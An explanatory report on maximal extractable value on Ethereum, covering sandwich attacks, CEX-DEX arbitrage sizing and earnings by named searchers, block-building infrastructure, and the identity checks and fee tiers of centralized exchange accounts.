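# Off-chain accounts, business relationships and order-flow deals in the largest MEV strategies

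## MEV, the firms that handle a transaction, and four kinds of access

Maximal extractable value (MEV) is the profit available from choosing which transactions go into a block on a blockchain, and in what order. Most of the research covers Ethereum, a network where thousands of computers keep copies of one ledger and, every twelve seconds, one of them gets the right to add a block of transactions. Controlling the order within a block is worth money because many transactions are trades, and the price of a trade depends on what came just before it. The traders who look for this profit are called searchers, and almost all of them run bots.

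Some of this trading requires only a wallet, which is software that holds a pair of cryptographic keys, and a program to run it. The largest strategies require more, which may include an account at an exchange that checks its customers' identity or an agreement with one of the firms that assemble blocks or control users' trades. These requirements determine who can enter the market, and in particular how far an AI agent with no legal identity could get in it.

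*SoK*, a survey of the field (Mancino and Sevim, 2026), traces the problem to August 2014, a year before Ethereum launched. A trader writing on Reddit as pmcgoohan warned that miners, who would order the network's transactions, could place their own trades around a customer's. Researchers later named the profit "miner extractable value". In September 2022 Ethereum replaced miners with validators, who lock up 32 ETH (ether, the network's currency) or more for the right to propose blocks, and the term became "maximal extractable value".

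### Pools, prices and the value of order

A decentralized exchange (DEX) is a set of programs, called smart contracts, that run on the blockchain. It has no staff or customer accounts. Each pool holds two tokens, and a trader swaps by putting in one and taking out the other. In a common simple design, the contract sets the price by keeping the product of the two balances constant.

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC, a token that tracks the dollar. The price is the ratio of the two, 2,000 USDC per ETH. A buyer who pays in 100,000 USDC gets 47.6 ETH, because that withdrawal leaves the product of the balances where it was. The buyer has paid 2,100 USDC per ETH on average, and the next buyer starts from about 2,205. (Real pools also take a fee, which this arithmetic leaves out.)

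Now suppose a searcher sees the order before it executes and makes an identical purchase first. The searcher receives the 47.6 ETH, and the original buyer gets only 43.3 ETH for the same money. The searcher then sells its ETH back to the pool for about 109,500 USDC, making a profit of about 9,500 USDC before fees at the buyer's expense. This is a sandwich attack. It combines front-running, which means trading just ahead of someone else's transaction, with back-running, which means trading just after it. Searchers build most of their strategies from these two moves. Users can limit the damage by setting a worst acceptable price, past which the swap fails.

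Transaction order can affect the price a user gets even when nobody is attacking. Canidio and Pahari (2025), in *Becoming Immutable*, collected 15,097 candidate blocks that competing firms built during eight minutes of December 2024, and simulated each user's swap in every candidate block that contained it. For half of the swaps, the price barely changed between candidates. For 7%, at least a third of the simulated prices differed from that swap's average by more than one percent.

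Mancino and Sevim give the general definition. Let s₀ be the state of the ledger, A the set of pending actions, and Σ(A) every possible ordering of every subset of A. Then

MEV(s₀, A) = max over σ in Σ(A) of profit(s₀, σ).

This is an upper limit. Searchers and block producers actually take less, because they compete, arrive late and sometimes fail. Measurement studies mostly estimate this smaller, realized amount.

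### From wallet to block

The 100,000 USDC swap begins when the buyer signs it in their wallet. The wallet must then send the transaction to someone who can put it in a block, and its route usually follows a default setting that the buyer may never have looked at. One route is the public mempool, a pool of pending transactions that anyone running a node can read. The other is a private channel, often called a private RPC, which passes the transaction to selected firms without broadcasting it. MetaMask, one of the most popular wallets, uses its own private channel by default.

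According to *The Viability of Blockchain Markets under Discrete Clearing and Paid Priority* (2026), the vast majority of trading on Ethereum's DEXs now passes through private channels. The firms that assemble blocks still read these transactions in plain text. Some channels also run order-flow auctions, in which searchers see part or all of a pending trade and bid for the right to back-run it. The user gets a share of the winning bid, and the auction's rules forbid front-running. Even so, Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues found 30,607 sandwiches of privately submitted Ethereum transactions over three years in *No Place to Hide* (2026).

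A private transaction may reach many block-assembling firms or only one. In *How Exclusive are Ethereum Transactions?*, Pahari and Canidio (2025) sorted 5,576 transactions of all kinds that made it onto the chain. They had seen 4,124 in the public mempool, 810 only in the candidate blocks of several firms, and 642 only in the blocks of a single firm. These 642 transactions accounted for 84% of the fees. The sample covers eight minutes and one channel for submitting blocks.

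Next, a searcher may notice that the buyer's swap will push the pool's price out of line with another pool, and prepare a trade to follow it. The searcher puts its transactions into a bundle, an ordered list to be executed as given, and sends it to one or more builders, the firms that assemble full blocks. Most builders run public interfaces for bundles, according to *Decentralization of Ethereum's Builder Market* (2024), so in principle a searcher doesn't need an existing relationship with them. Sending transactions privately also saves money for searchers who expect to lose races. *The Viability of Blockchain Markets under Discrete Clearing and Paid Priority* points out that a failed transaction from the public mempool still pays its fee, while a privately sent one that does not execute pays no priority fee.

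The builder combines bundles, private transactions and transactions from the public mempool into the most valuable block it can make, and bids to have that block published. It sends the block and the bid to a relay, an intermediary trusted by both the builder and the proposer, the validator whose turn it is to publish a block. The relay checks the block and shows the proposer only a short header and the bid. It releases the contents only after the proposer has signed the header of the highest bid, so the proposer cannot copy a searcher's trade out of the block and keep the profit. Builders resubmit continuously as prices move, and up to 5,000 candidate blocks may compete for one place on the chain.

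This division of labour is called proposer-builder separation, and the software that carries it out is MEV-Boost. By December 2025, MEV-Boost accounted for more than 92.5% of Ethereum's blocks (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms*).

Payments follow the same chain. The buyer pays a fee that includes a priority tip for the builder. The searcher also pays a tip and often adds a direct transfer to the builder. Competition determines how much the searcher pays. For arbitrage between two DEX pools, the Ethereum documentation page *Maximal extractable value (MEV)* puts the payment at 90% or more of the searcher's revenue when many bots compete for the same trade. The builder then pays its bid to the proposer, normally through a transaction at the end of the block, and keeps the difference. Builders sometimes bid more than they collect and lose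 money on the block.

No part of the hand-off between builder and proposer is in Ethereum's protocol yet. A planned upgrade, described on ethereum.org's page *Glamsterdam*, would add it to the protocol and remove the need for a trusted relay. According to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sets Dec. 15 Hoodi Test After Glamsterdam Review Finds 200 Issues* (2026), developers have scheduled a run on a test network for 15 December 2026 but have set no date for the live network. This change would affect only the last step, so wallets and searchers would still have to reach builders through the channels described above.

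### Atomic and non-atomic MEV

Atomic MEV starts and finishes on one chain within one block. In the Ethereum documentation's example, a searcher turned 1,000 ETH into 1,045 ETH because two exchanges, Uniswap and Sushiswap, priced ETH differently against DAI, a token pegged to the dollar. Both trades were in a single transaction, so if the second had failed, the blockchain would have cancelled the first, and the searcher would not have been left with unwanted tokens.

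"Atomic" also has a stricter sense. According to the same documentation page, a sandwich "isn't atomic" because its two halves are separate transactions with another user's trade between them. Zhang and colleagues count sandwiches as atomic because the profit is complete within the block. The looser sense is more useful here because it separates strategies carried out entirely on-chain from those that require off-chain steps.

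In non-atomic MEV, part of the trade happens on another venue or at another time. The main case is arbitrage between a DEX and a centralized exchange (CEX), a company such as Binance that holds its customers' accounts. Wu, Sui and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* that 19 large searchers took in $233.8 million from this arbitrage over 19 months. If the price of ETH rises to 2,040 USDC on the CEX while it is still 2,000 in the pool from the earlier example, a searcher can spend about 19,900 USDC in the pool and receive 9.85 ETH, which raises the pool's price to 2,040. Selling that ETH on the CEX brings in about 20,100 USDC, a gain of roughly 200 before fees and the payment to the builder.

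No mechanism makes the two legs execute together. Wu and colleagues assume that searchers trade in the pool first and sell on the CEX once they know that the block includes their trade. If the CEX price has fallen to 2,010 by then, the gain of 200 becomes a loss of about 100. The chain also doesn't record the CEX leg, so the arbitrage looks like an ordinary swap there, and researchers have to infer it from timing and prices.

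### Permissions and costs

The chain from wallet to proposer has several doors, and they open on different terms.

| Kind of access | What a newcomer needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open | A wallet and software | Swapping in a DEX pool, reading the public mempool |
| Paid | The posted price, or the winning bid | Buying a place in a block through a builder's public interface |
| Negotiated | A counterparty's agreement, which it may refuse | Joining a feed of user trades that only approved searchers receive |
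| Verified | Documents that establish the identity of a legal person | Opening an account at a centralized exchange |

Some order-flow auctions are open to any searcher, but outsiders get less information than searchers who have negotiated access. Heimbach and colleagues compare four auctions. MEV-Share publishes its feed to everyone but lets users hide details of their trades. MEVBlocker runs both a permissionless stream and a curated one, mixes in decoy transactions, and removes the worst price a user will accept. Blink and Merkle, which has since merged into Blink, admit only searchers who have completed an onboarding process, and show them the whole transaction.

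Capital and speed are a separate category from access. Wu and colleagues list capital, fast infrastructure, the risk of holding tokens and uncertainty about inclusion as the barriers to CEX-DEX arbitrage, all of which are financial costs or risks. A searcher with too little money can start small or raise more, but a searcher whom an exchange has turned away cannot gain access by bidding more. For atomic trades, a searcher can need almost no capital, because some lending contracts offer flash loans, which require no credit history and are taken out and repaid within one transaction.

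On-chain data can show that a handful of bots win most trades of some type, but that concentration alone does not reveal whether permissions or costs kept the others out. *Towards Decentralized Searcher Competition in MEV Markets* (Sarenche and Liu, 2026) models each searcher with a coverage probability, the chance that it discovers a given kind of opportunity and submits a trade before the deadline. A low probability could equally mean that the searcher has a slow server or that it lacks a private feed its rivals receive.

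A single strategy can also require several kinds of access. In CEX-DEX arbitrage, anyone can trade in the on-chain pool and bid for a place in the block, but the trade on the centralized exchange requires a verified account. Without that account, a searcher cannot complete the arbitrage in this form, regardless of their code or bid. Some searchers also negotiate an arrangement with a particular builder.

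### Unnamed in public, known to a partner

Blockchain addresses are pseudonyms. Anyone can follow an address's trades over time, but nothing in the ledger ties it to a person or company, and large searchers rarely disclose which addresses are theirs. Wu and colleagues identified 23 searchers who accounted for about 99% of CEX-DEX arbitrage volume. They kept the real identities of only two, Wintermute and SCP, and gave the others made-up labels. One of these, "Kayle", grew from a minor player into one of the leaders after June 2024.

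Even the number of separate players is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues observe that one searcher often trades from hundreds of addresses for technical reasons, not to hide. Heimbach and colleagues found that seven bots made all the sandwiches of private transactions they counted, and similarities in the bots' code and deployment history suggest that one entity runs all seven.

These gaps don't show that anonymous traders dominate the business. A label like "Kayle" means that outside researchers could not identify the operator from public data. If the operator sells ETH on an exchange that checks identity, the exchange has a named customer on file, either the operator or a partner trading on its behalf. Negotiated access also suggests that a firm knows who the trader is, but less strongly. Blink has dealt with every searcher on its approved list, whatever proof of identity it required, and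 none of that correspondence is on the blockchain.

Builders are harder to classify because two different relationships with a searcher can look identical on-chain. A builder that takes bundles through a public interface may know a searcher only by a key and a record of past bids, while a builder that has agreed terms with a trading firm presumably knows the firm's identity.

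## Arbitrage between centralized and decentralized exchanges, step by step

CEX-DEX arbitrage exists because the two kinds of exchange update their prices at different speeds. On a centralized exchange such as Binance, the price of ETH can change many times a second. A pool on Ethereum keeps its old price until someone trades against it, and no trade can execute before the next block, which may be twelve seconds away. If the Binance price jumps in the meantime, the pool's price becomes stale, and whoever trades against the pool first in the next block can profit from correcting it.

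### Sizing the trade

*Non-Atomic Arbitrage in Decentralized Finance* (Heimbach, Pahari and Schertenleib, 2024) works out how much a searcher should buy. Suppose a constant-product pool holds 10,000 ETH and 20 million USDC, for a price of 2,000 USDC per ETH, and charges a 0.05% fee on what a trader pays in. ETH then rises to $2,010 on the CEX, where the "taker" fee for selling immediately is 0.01725%. One USDC counts as one dollar throughout.

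Every ETH that the searcher buys makes the next one more expensive. The searcher should therefore stop when the next ETH would cost as much in the pool as it would bring on the CEX. After the taker fee, an ETH brings $2,009.65 on the CEX. In the pool it costs the current price divided by 0.9995, because of the pool's fee. The two amounts are equal when the pool's price reaches

p = P(1 − f)(1 − g) = 2,010 × 0.9995 × 0.9998275 ≈ 2,008.65,

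where P is the CEX price, f the pool's fee and g the CEX's fee.

The product of the two balances, here 2 × 10¹¹, stays constant, so at a price of 2,008.65 the pool must hold √(2 × 10¹¹ / 2,008.65), or about 9,978.45 ETH. The searcher therefore takes out 21.55 ETH. The pool's USDC balance has to rise by 43,196, and the searcher pays 43,217 USDC including the fee. Selling the ETH on the CEX brings in $43,318, less a fee of about $7. The profit is about $93 before gas (the network's charge for executing a transaction) and the payment to the builder.

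Heimbach and colleagues' general formula gives the same answer:

profit = L(√p − √p₀)² / ((1 − f)√p₀),

where p₀ is the pool's starting price and L is the square root of the product of the balances. If the CEX price were below about $2,001.35, the two fees would use up the whole gap and there would be no trade worth making. Above that point the profit grows roughly with the square of the remaining gap. At a CEX price of $2,020 it would be about $433, more than four times as much as at $2,010.

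Large price moves therefore matter far more than small ones. Heimbach and colleagues found a correlation of 0.725 between ETH's daily volatility and the daily volume of this arbitrage. Volume rose sharply when the exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 and again when USDC briefly lost its dollar peg in March 2023.

While one Ethereum block was being prepared on 16 October 2023, the price of ETH on Binance rose from 1,564.61 to 1,574.63 USDT (a token pegged to the dollar). The price in Uniswap's ETH-USDT pool rose from 1,563.57 at the start of the block to 1,574.15 at the end, almost exactly the Binance price, as the formula predicts. Three searchers made 26 arbitrage swaps in that block, worth $6 million in total, and one of them made 23 of the swaps.

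### Bidding for the first place

Anyone watching both prices can see the $93, but only the first trade in the pool can collect it. The searcher signs its swap, attaches a payment for the builder and sends it privately, without knowing what its rivals are offering.

Jia and Yu (2026), in *Optimal Trading Speed on Blockchain*, model this contest with two arbitrageurs who each choose what share of the prize to pay. If both transactions arrive in time for the same block, the higher payment wins. If a block is produced between their arrivals, the earlier transaction wins regardless of payment. Long intervals between blocks make the same-block case more likely, and competition then pushes payments towards the full value of the prize. Ethereum's twelve-second interval is long compared with the time it takes to send a message from one region of the world to another, which can be on the order of 100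 milliseconds.

Builders' bids for the October 2023 block began to rise about five seconds after the Binance price started to move. The searcher that made 23 of the swaps paid 11.15 ETH in fees to the winning builder, which paid the proposer 10.32 ETH. Heimbach and colleagues link the searcher and the builder to the same owner.

### Inventory on both venues

The searcher in the example buys ETH with USDC on Ethereum and sells ETH on the CEX a moment later. Depositing the ETH it just bought would take too long, so it must already hold ETH on the exchange. In the table, the searcher starts with 100,000 USDC in its wallet and 50 ETH in its exchange account. The table leaves out gas and the builder's payment.

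| | Wallet on Ethereum | Account on the CEX | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100,000 USDC | 50 ETH | 50 ETH and 100,000 USDC |
| After | 56,783 USDC and 21.55 ETH | 28.45 ETH and 43,311 USDC | 50 ETH and 100,093 USDC |

The searcher owns as much ETH as before and 93 more USDC, but more of its ETH is now in its wallet and more of its USDC is on the CEX. After a second trade of the same size, it would have about 7 ETH left on the CEX and 13,600 USDC in its wallet, too little of either for a third. It would then have to move funds between the venues or wait for the price to move the other way, which would reverse the flows.

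TraderMath's *Arbitrage Opportunities in Crypto*, a teaching page, says the primary constraint on such trades is having to place capital on every venue in advance. It also says that a balance on an exchange is an unsecured claim on the company, so the searcher may lose it if the exchange fails. The searcher's tokens also carry price risk. Unless it hedges, a searcher that keeps 50 ETH loses about $1,000 when ETH falls by 1%, which is more than it would earn from ten trades like this one.

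Some of this rebalancing appears to happen on-chain. Wu and colleagues found private swaps that could not have earned enough to cover even the network's base fee at any plausible hedging time, and interpret them as inventory adjustments. SCP paid builders an average of 0.0021 ETH for these swaps and 0.0081 ETH for its arbitrage trades. The lower payment fits this interpretation, because a firm that is only adjusting its inventory has less reason to pay for priority.

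### Failed trades and price moves

The searcher's risk depends on which leg comes first. If it waits for the block before selling on the CEX, it loses little beyond the missed opportunity when the DEX trade fails, but it bears the risk that the price moves between its bid and its sale. In the example, it breaks even, before gas and the builder's payment, if it can sell at $2,005.67.

Paying the builder makes this margin much thinner. Wu and colleagues estimate that Wintermute kept about 21% of its revenue on the median trade. A searcher that keeps the same share of the $93 has about $20 left after paying the builder, and a fall of roughly 90 cents, or 0.045%, in the price of ETH would wipe it out. The payment is due once the trade is in the block, regardless of how the CEX price moves afterwards.

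The searcher can instead send both legs at the same time. This locks in the CEX price but leaves the searcher 21.55 ETH short if the DEX trade fails. *Second Thoughts* (Adadurov, Barseghyan and colleagues, 2026) models this version of the trade. The DEX leg may fail because a rival took the opportunity, the payment was too low, the message arrived late or the builder left the transaction out. The searcher must then buy back the ETH on the CEX immediately, try the DEX again in the next block, or wait a few seconds for a better price. In the worked example, buying back at an unchanged CEX price costs two taker fees, about $15 in total. If ETH has risen by another $5, the loss is about $108 larger.

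Public data cannot show in which order searchers trade the two legs, or whether they all use the same order. Wu and colleagues estimate that hedging was most profitable half a second after the scheduled block time for SCP and a second and a half after it for Wintermute, which is consistent with waiting for the on-chain trade before hedging. But their method assumes that the hedge follows the on-chain trade, so this is weak evidence against sending both legs together.

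### Identifying a trade with one visible leg

Since the CEX leg leaves no trace on the blockchain, researchers look for swaps that would make little sense without one. Heimbach and colleagues examined 77 million swaps on five Ethereum DEXs between September 2022 and October 2023. They counted a transaction as likely non-atomic arbitrage if it met five conditions:

- It made exactly one swap and was not part of a known type of atomic MEV.
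- It had not appeared in the public mempool.
- It paid the builder directly or offered a priority fee above a set minimum.
- No other trader had already swapped in the same direction in that pool and block.
- It exchanged two established tokens that also trade on centralized exchanges.

In a test on searchers that earlier work had already linked to this business, the filters caught 58% of the swaps by beaverbuild's searchers and 88% of those by the searchers of two other builders. Across all swaps, they caught only 2.8%. An ordinary trader could still meet all five conditions, and a searcher making a less valuable trade could fail one.

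The selected swaps added up to $132 billion, nearly 30% of the five exchanges' total volume. Eleven searchers made more than 80% of these swaps by volume, and the researchers grouped them into eight separate entities based on evidence of ownership. The two largest searchers had 49%. These figures measure how much searchers traded, not how much they earned.

Wu and colleagues studied earnings using data from 8 August 2023 to 8 March 2025. They kept the tests for privacy and for the first swap in a pool, and changed or added others. They removed atomic MEV, liquidations (forced sales of loan collateral), trades that had won an order-flow auction, and transactions sent through contracts and bots that serve ordinary users. Their most important change was to accept transactions with several swaps if the swaps together exchanged one token for another and a major CEX listed both tokens. The rule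 of one swap per transaction had missed searchers who split a purchase across several pools to get a better price.

This produced 8.7 million candidate transactions. Wu and colleagues removed those with missing price data or with revenue too low to cover the base fee, and excluded four searchers who seemed not to hedge within ten seconds. That left 7,203,560 trades by 19 searchers.

### Inferring revenue from later prices

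To estimate what each trade earned, Wu and colleagues use a markout, which values a trade at market prices some time after it happened. If a searcher receives x units of token A from a pool and pays y units of token B, its markout revenue at time t is

MR(t) = x · P_A(t) − y · P_B(t) − CEX taker fees,

where P_A(t) and P_B(t) are the tokens' dollar prices on Binance. In the worked example x is 21.55 ETH and y is 43,217 USDC. If ETH is still at $2,010 at time t, the formula gives $43,318 − $43,217 − $7, with rounding the same $93 as before.

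The hedging time, t, is difficult to choose. Wu and colleagues calculated each trade's revenue per dollar traded at 23 times, from one second before the scheduled block time to ten seconds after it. They assumed that each searcher always hedged at the time when its median revenue per dollar was highest. They reasoned that the price gap tends to widen until the searcher starts selling on the CEX, which pushes the price against it. They subtracted the base fee from the revenue to get the extracted value, then subtracted the payments to builders to get the searcher's profit.

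The shape of the curve depends on what a searcher trades. Wintermute and SCP mostly trade the largest tokens, often in amounts above $10,000, and nearly 90% of trades by searchers of this type earn less than 0.2% of the amount traded. Their returns fade slowly after the peak, as expected when large markets absorb the hedge. Smaller searchers tend to trade less popular tokens in amounts below $5,000 and typically earn between 0.2% and 1.2% per trade. Their returns collapse right after the peak.

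### Who earned the $233.8 million

The 19 searchers extracted a total of $233.8 million on $241.7 billion of trading volume, or slightly less than 0.1%. The individual estimates add up to about $144 million received by builders and about $90 million kept by the searchers. The table lists the five searchers with the highest revenue, using Wu and colleagues' labels.

| Searcher | Volume | Estimated revenue | Paid to builders | Estimated profit | Median profit margin |
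|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wintermute | $74.8 billion | $71.4 million | $47.1 million | $24.3 million | 20.9% |
| SCP | $63.5 billion | $71.1 million | $57.4 million | $13.7 million | 18.5% |
| Kayle | $41.0 billion | $28.3 million | $16.0 million | $12.3 million | 27.9% |
| Shen | $12.3 billion | $18.1 million | $6.3 million | $11.8 million | 53.2% |
| Lucian | $3.9 billion | $10.9 million | $3.9 million | $7.0 million | 45.8% |

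Wintermute's median revenue was $11.36 per trade and its median profit $1.65, so the $93 in the worked example would have been an unusually good trade. The leaders made their money by repeating small gains millions of times. Shen earned nearly as much profit as Kayle on less than a third of the volume. Comparisons with Wintermute and SCP are harder because some of their payments went to builders under the same ownership.

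Wintermute, SCP and Kayle together took $170.8 million, or 73% of the extracted value. Their share rose to about 90% in the first quarter of 2025. By then, only 11 of the 23 searchers that Wu and colleagues originally labelled were still active. Yet there were more than seven times as many trades per day as in the third quarter of 2023, so newcomers were not failing for lack of opportunities.

### How far to trust the total

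Nobody outside the trading firms and their exchanges can see the hedges, so Wu and colleagues rely on assumptions, several of which push their revenue estimate up. They assume that every searcher hedges at the time most favourable for its median trade and pays Binance's lowest fee rate. They also use the midpoint between buying and selling prices and ignore the hedge's effect on the price, which matters most for thinly traded tokens. They therefore describe their figures as upper-bound estimates.

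*Just-in-Time Resale in an Ahead-of-Time Auction for Faster Execution* (2026), which applies a similar method to the Arbitrum network, points out that a real trader may unwind a position gradually or keep part of it. The calculation assumes a single sale at one moment, so its estimate could be too high or too low, depending on how the price moved.

The upper bound covers only the trades in the sample, so the whole market could be larger. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their filters miss some trades. They also cannot see private rebates from builders, which would raise searchers' profits.

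*Where Does MEV Really Come From?*, by Ladóczki, Rásonyi and Tapolcai, suggests that the missing volume could be considerable. They studied one large ETH-USDT pool in September 2025, where filters like Wu and colleagues' identified about $2.0 million of CEX-DEX arbitrage a day out of $6.4 million in total trading. Their own model, which allows for sudden price jumps, predicts $3.7 million, while a standard model in which prices move only in small steps predicts $0.4 million. Such jumps do happen, as when ETH went from $3,542 to $3,640 on Binance within a single second on 9 December 2024. Still, the $3.7 million is an estimate of how much arbitrageurs would need to trade to keep the pool in line with Binance. It leaves out other traders, who may happen to move the pool's price toward Binance's, so it doesn't prove that hidden arbitrageurs made up the difference.

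### The leaders in 2026

The 2026 figures cover trading volume and payments to builders but include no revenue estimate to compare with the $233.8 million. *The State of Ethereum Block Building since 2024, Part I* (Rosenmayr and Samadi, 2026) reports that CEX-DEX arbitrage accounted for about 38% of Uniswap's volume on Ethereum in its latest data. The share rose and fell with market volatility, from above 45% at the start of 2025 to as low as 5% around the start of 2026. CEX-DEX arbitrage often accounts for about half of all priority payments by MEV searchers.

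Wintermute made about 70% of the payments for this kind of arbitrage in the first three months of 2026. SCP's share had fallen to about 5% after a shared system called BuilderNet replaced beaverbuild, the builder SCP was tied to. A new competitor then appeared and soon matched Wintermute, and the two together made 83% of the payments. Rosenmayr and Samadi identify the competitor only by the start of its contract address, 0xbdb3ba, and nobody has publicly identified the team behind it. Its contract can combine more than 50 swaps in a single transaction. Heimbach and colleagues' rule of one swap per transaction would have excluded such transactions.

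A newcomer can still reach the top of this market, as Kayle did in 2024, but the market seems to have room for only two or three leaders at a time. Shares of payments overstate the profit shares of searchers that give away more of their revenue than others do. Rosenmayr and Samadi assume that searchers keep about 10% of revenue on average and up to 30% on the largest opportunities, a lower range than Wu and colleagues' estimates. Rosenmayr and Samadi attribute Wintermute's lead to speed, inventory and low exchange fees. Their employer, the investment firm Greenfield, has stakes in nuConstruct, which develops faster confirmations, and in the parent company of Titan, the largest builder.

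### What faster confirmations would change

Much of the risk in this trade comes from the twelve-second wait between Ethereum blocks. Adadurov and colleagues simulated splitting that wait into one-second "subslots", so that a searcher could trade and learn the result every second. They used Binance prices and trades in three ETH-USDC pools on Uniswap from July to September 2025.

Their simulated searcher has a 35% chance of landing any DEX trade it attempts. When it fails or stays out, a second trader, who stands for the rest of the market, takes the opportunity. In the main version the searcher is averse to risk and enters only if

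expected profit − λ × standard deviation of profit ≥ θ,

where λ measures its dislike of risk and θ is the smallest return it will accept. The expected profit includes the cost of getting out of a failed trade by the best of the three routes described earlier.

With one-second subslots, this searcher landed 535% more trades and its volume rose by 203%. The average trade was about half as large because small price gaps became worth pursuing. The increase was similar when the researchers set the chance of landing a trade at 20% or 50%.

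The comparison by Adadurov and colleagues suggests that lower risk explains the smaller part of the increase, although they credit the increase to it. They also simulated a simple searcher that ignores risk and attempts every opportunity. It made 371% more trades and traded 168% more volume, only because it had twelve chances to trade instead of one. Lower risk can account only for the difference between the two searchers.

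The simulation also makes faster trading look easier than it would be. In it, gas is free, the searcher never runs out of capital, and Binance fills any order instantly at the best price without a fee. Free gas matters particularly for the many small trades that produce the headline number. The chance of landing a trade is also fixed, although faster confirmations could attract more competitors and lower it. All six researchers work at nuConstruct. Its product TOOL lets proposers divide their blocks into subslots of 200 milliseconds to one second (Rosenmayr and Samadi, 2026, *The State of Ethereum Block Building since 2024, Part II*).

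Evidence from a live network is less favourable. In July 2025, Base, a blockchain that Coinbase operates, cut its effective block interval from two seconds to 200 milliseconds. Jia and Yu compared an ETH-USDC pool there with one on Arbitrum, where the interval stayed the same. Arbitrageurs' gross profit from the Base pool fell by about 29%, but their net profit rose by 40% because they paid much less for priority. Their bids on the largest trades fell by 73%.

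Trading volume in the Base pool fell by 18% after the change, whereas the subslot simulation predicts a large rise for its searcher. One likely reason is that the simulation keeps the amount of money in each pool almost constant, while the depth of the Base pool fell by about 19%. Jia and Yu's model predicts such a fall for very fast blocks, because a professional liquidity provider can withdraw its tokens just before an arbitrage trade arrives, which leaves more of the losses to everyone else. The same numbers might not hold on Ethereum, because Base started from two-second blocks and has a single operator that orders transactions.

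Shorter block intervals would also make speed more important relative to bidding. On Ethereum today, a searcher that is slightly slower than its rivals can often still make the same block and outbid them. With very short intervals, the faster searcher's trade may already have executed, and no bid can displace it. Wu and colleagues doubt that shorter block times would do much to reduce the dominance of the leading firms.

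## The exchange account: identity checks, fee tiers, credit and server location

Anyone can see the prices on a centralized exchange, but trading there requires an account. Binance's *Market Data Only URLs* lists addresses where a program can read order books, best prices and recent trades without an API key, the credential that links a program to an account. A newcomer without an account can therefore compare prices on Binance and a Uniswap pool and spot the $93 opportunity in the worked example.

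To sell the ETH, the program has to sign its order with a key from an exchange account. With that key, it can trade all day without anyone logging in. But the exchange opens accounts only for people or companies it has identified, and the account's terms determine how much of the $93 is left.

### Opening the account

Exchanges check identity because anti-money-laundering law requires it. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets the international standard, extended its customer identification rules to crypto exchanges in 2019. EU law puts similar duties on firms that exchange or hold crypto-assets for customers. The US regulation in eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers* requires "covered financial institutions" to identify and verify a company's beneficial owners when the company opens an account. Banks and securities brokers are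 covered, but a crypto exchange's status depends on how it is licensed.

An individual usually gives a name and address, uploads a government identity document and takes a live photograph of their face. A trading firm normally opens a company account, which takes longer because the exchange also has to find out who owns and controls the company. Exchanges call this check KYB, for "know your business".

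According to Binance's *How to Complete Entity Verification* (2018), last updated in May 2025, the applicant enters the company's registration number, legal form, shareholding structure and line of business, and explains where its wealth and trading funds come from. The applicant then names the company's directors, its ultimate beneficial owners (the people who own or control it at the end of any chain of holding companies), anyone else with significant control, and everyone authorised to trade. All of them need identity documents, and the main trader must also pass a liveness check, in which a camera confirms that a real person is present. Binance (2025) also requires proof of operating address for every corporate account.

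A company's nationality can disqualify it from opening an account. Binance's main exchange doesn't accept US users. Binance's *Assessment of Applying Entities with US Connections* describes a checklist that its compliance staff complete for companies with US ties. US companies can apply to Binance.US, a separate legal entity with its own trading systems.

Binance.US asks for a certificate of incorporation, a signed operating agreement, a chart showing each owner's percentage, and a bank statement and proof of address from the last 90 days. The beneficial owner signs an ownership form and supplies a tax number, an identity document and proof of address. The person who creates the account also uploads their own identity document and has their face scanned. Opening the account is free, but the review can take several weeks. Another exchange, BTSE, asks for a board resolution authorising the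 account, plus identity documents and a selfie from each director, each authorised trader and each owner of 25% or more.

### Limits, freezes and closures

Exchanges can revoke approval later. Their terms generally let them request new documents, delay withdrawals, or freeze or close an account, for instance when they suspect money laundering or receive a court order.

An account freeze is especially damaging to a CEX-DEX searcher. The searcher in the worked example kept 50 ETH on the exchange, about half its holdings. If the exchange froze that balance, the searcher could still use the tokens in its wallet but could no longer offset a purchase from the pool. If the freeze came between the two legs of a trade, it would also be left holding 21.55 ETH it had meant to sell. People illicitly trade verified accounts, and exchanges can freeze these along with the money in them.

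Withdrawal limits are a milder problem. A searcher that trades large amounts needs a high limit because it has to bring USDC back from the exchange after a run of trades in one direction.

### What an ordinary fee does to the trade

The worked example used a taker fee of 0.01725%, the rate Binance charges its largest customers. Under Binance's October 2024 spot fee schedule (Binance, 2024), an ordinary customer pays 0.10%, or 0.095% on pairs with USDC. Paying the fee in BNB, Binance's own token, lowers the 0.10% rate to 0.075%.

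With a fee of 0.10%, the searcher should stop buying earlier, when the pool's price reaches

2,010 × 0.9995 × 0.999 ≈ 2,006.99.

It now takes out 17.42 ETH instead of 21.55 and pays 34,917 USDC. Selling the ETH on the exchange brings in $35,013, less a $35 fee. The profit is about $61, down from $93.

Small gaps suffer more. The CEX price must exceed the pool's price by at least

1 / ((1 − f)(1 − g)) − 1,

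where f is the pool's fee and g the exchange's. With the pool's fee at 0.05%, that comes to 0.067% for Binance's largest customers and 0.150% for ordinary ones. If ETH costs 2,000 USDC in the pool, the large customer can start trading once the Binance price passes $2,001.35, while the ordinary customer has no trade at all until $2,003. By then the large customer could make about $3.40 before gas and the builder's payment. That is little money, but the profit grows in proportion to the pool, and Wintermute's median trade brought in only $11.36.

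Fees differ widely between exchanges. Binance.US charges 0.02% on nearly all pairs, and 0.01% for customers who trade $500 million or more in 30 days. When it launched the 0.02% rate, Binance.US (2026) listed its competitors' entry-level fees as 0.40% at Kraken and 1.20% at Coinbase. The table applies each rate to the same pool and the same CEX price of $2,010.

| Account | Taker fee | Smallest gap worth trading | Profit at $2,010 |
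|---|---|---|---|
| Binance, ordinary | 0.10% | 0.150% | $61 |
| Binance, ordinary, fee paid in BNB | 0.075% | 0.125% | $70 |
| Binance VIP 3, fee paid in BNB | 0.045% | 0.095% | $82 |
| Binance VIP 5, fee paid in BNB | 0.02325% | 0.073% | $91 |
| Binance VIP 9, fee paid in BNB | 0.01725% | 0.067% | $93 |
| Binance.US, under $500 million in 30 days | 0.02% | 0.070% | $92 |
| Kraken, entry level | 0.40% | 0.452% | $1 |
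| Coinbase, entry level | 1.20% | 1.265% | No trade |

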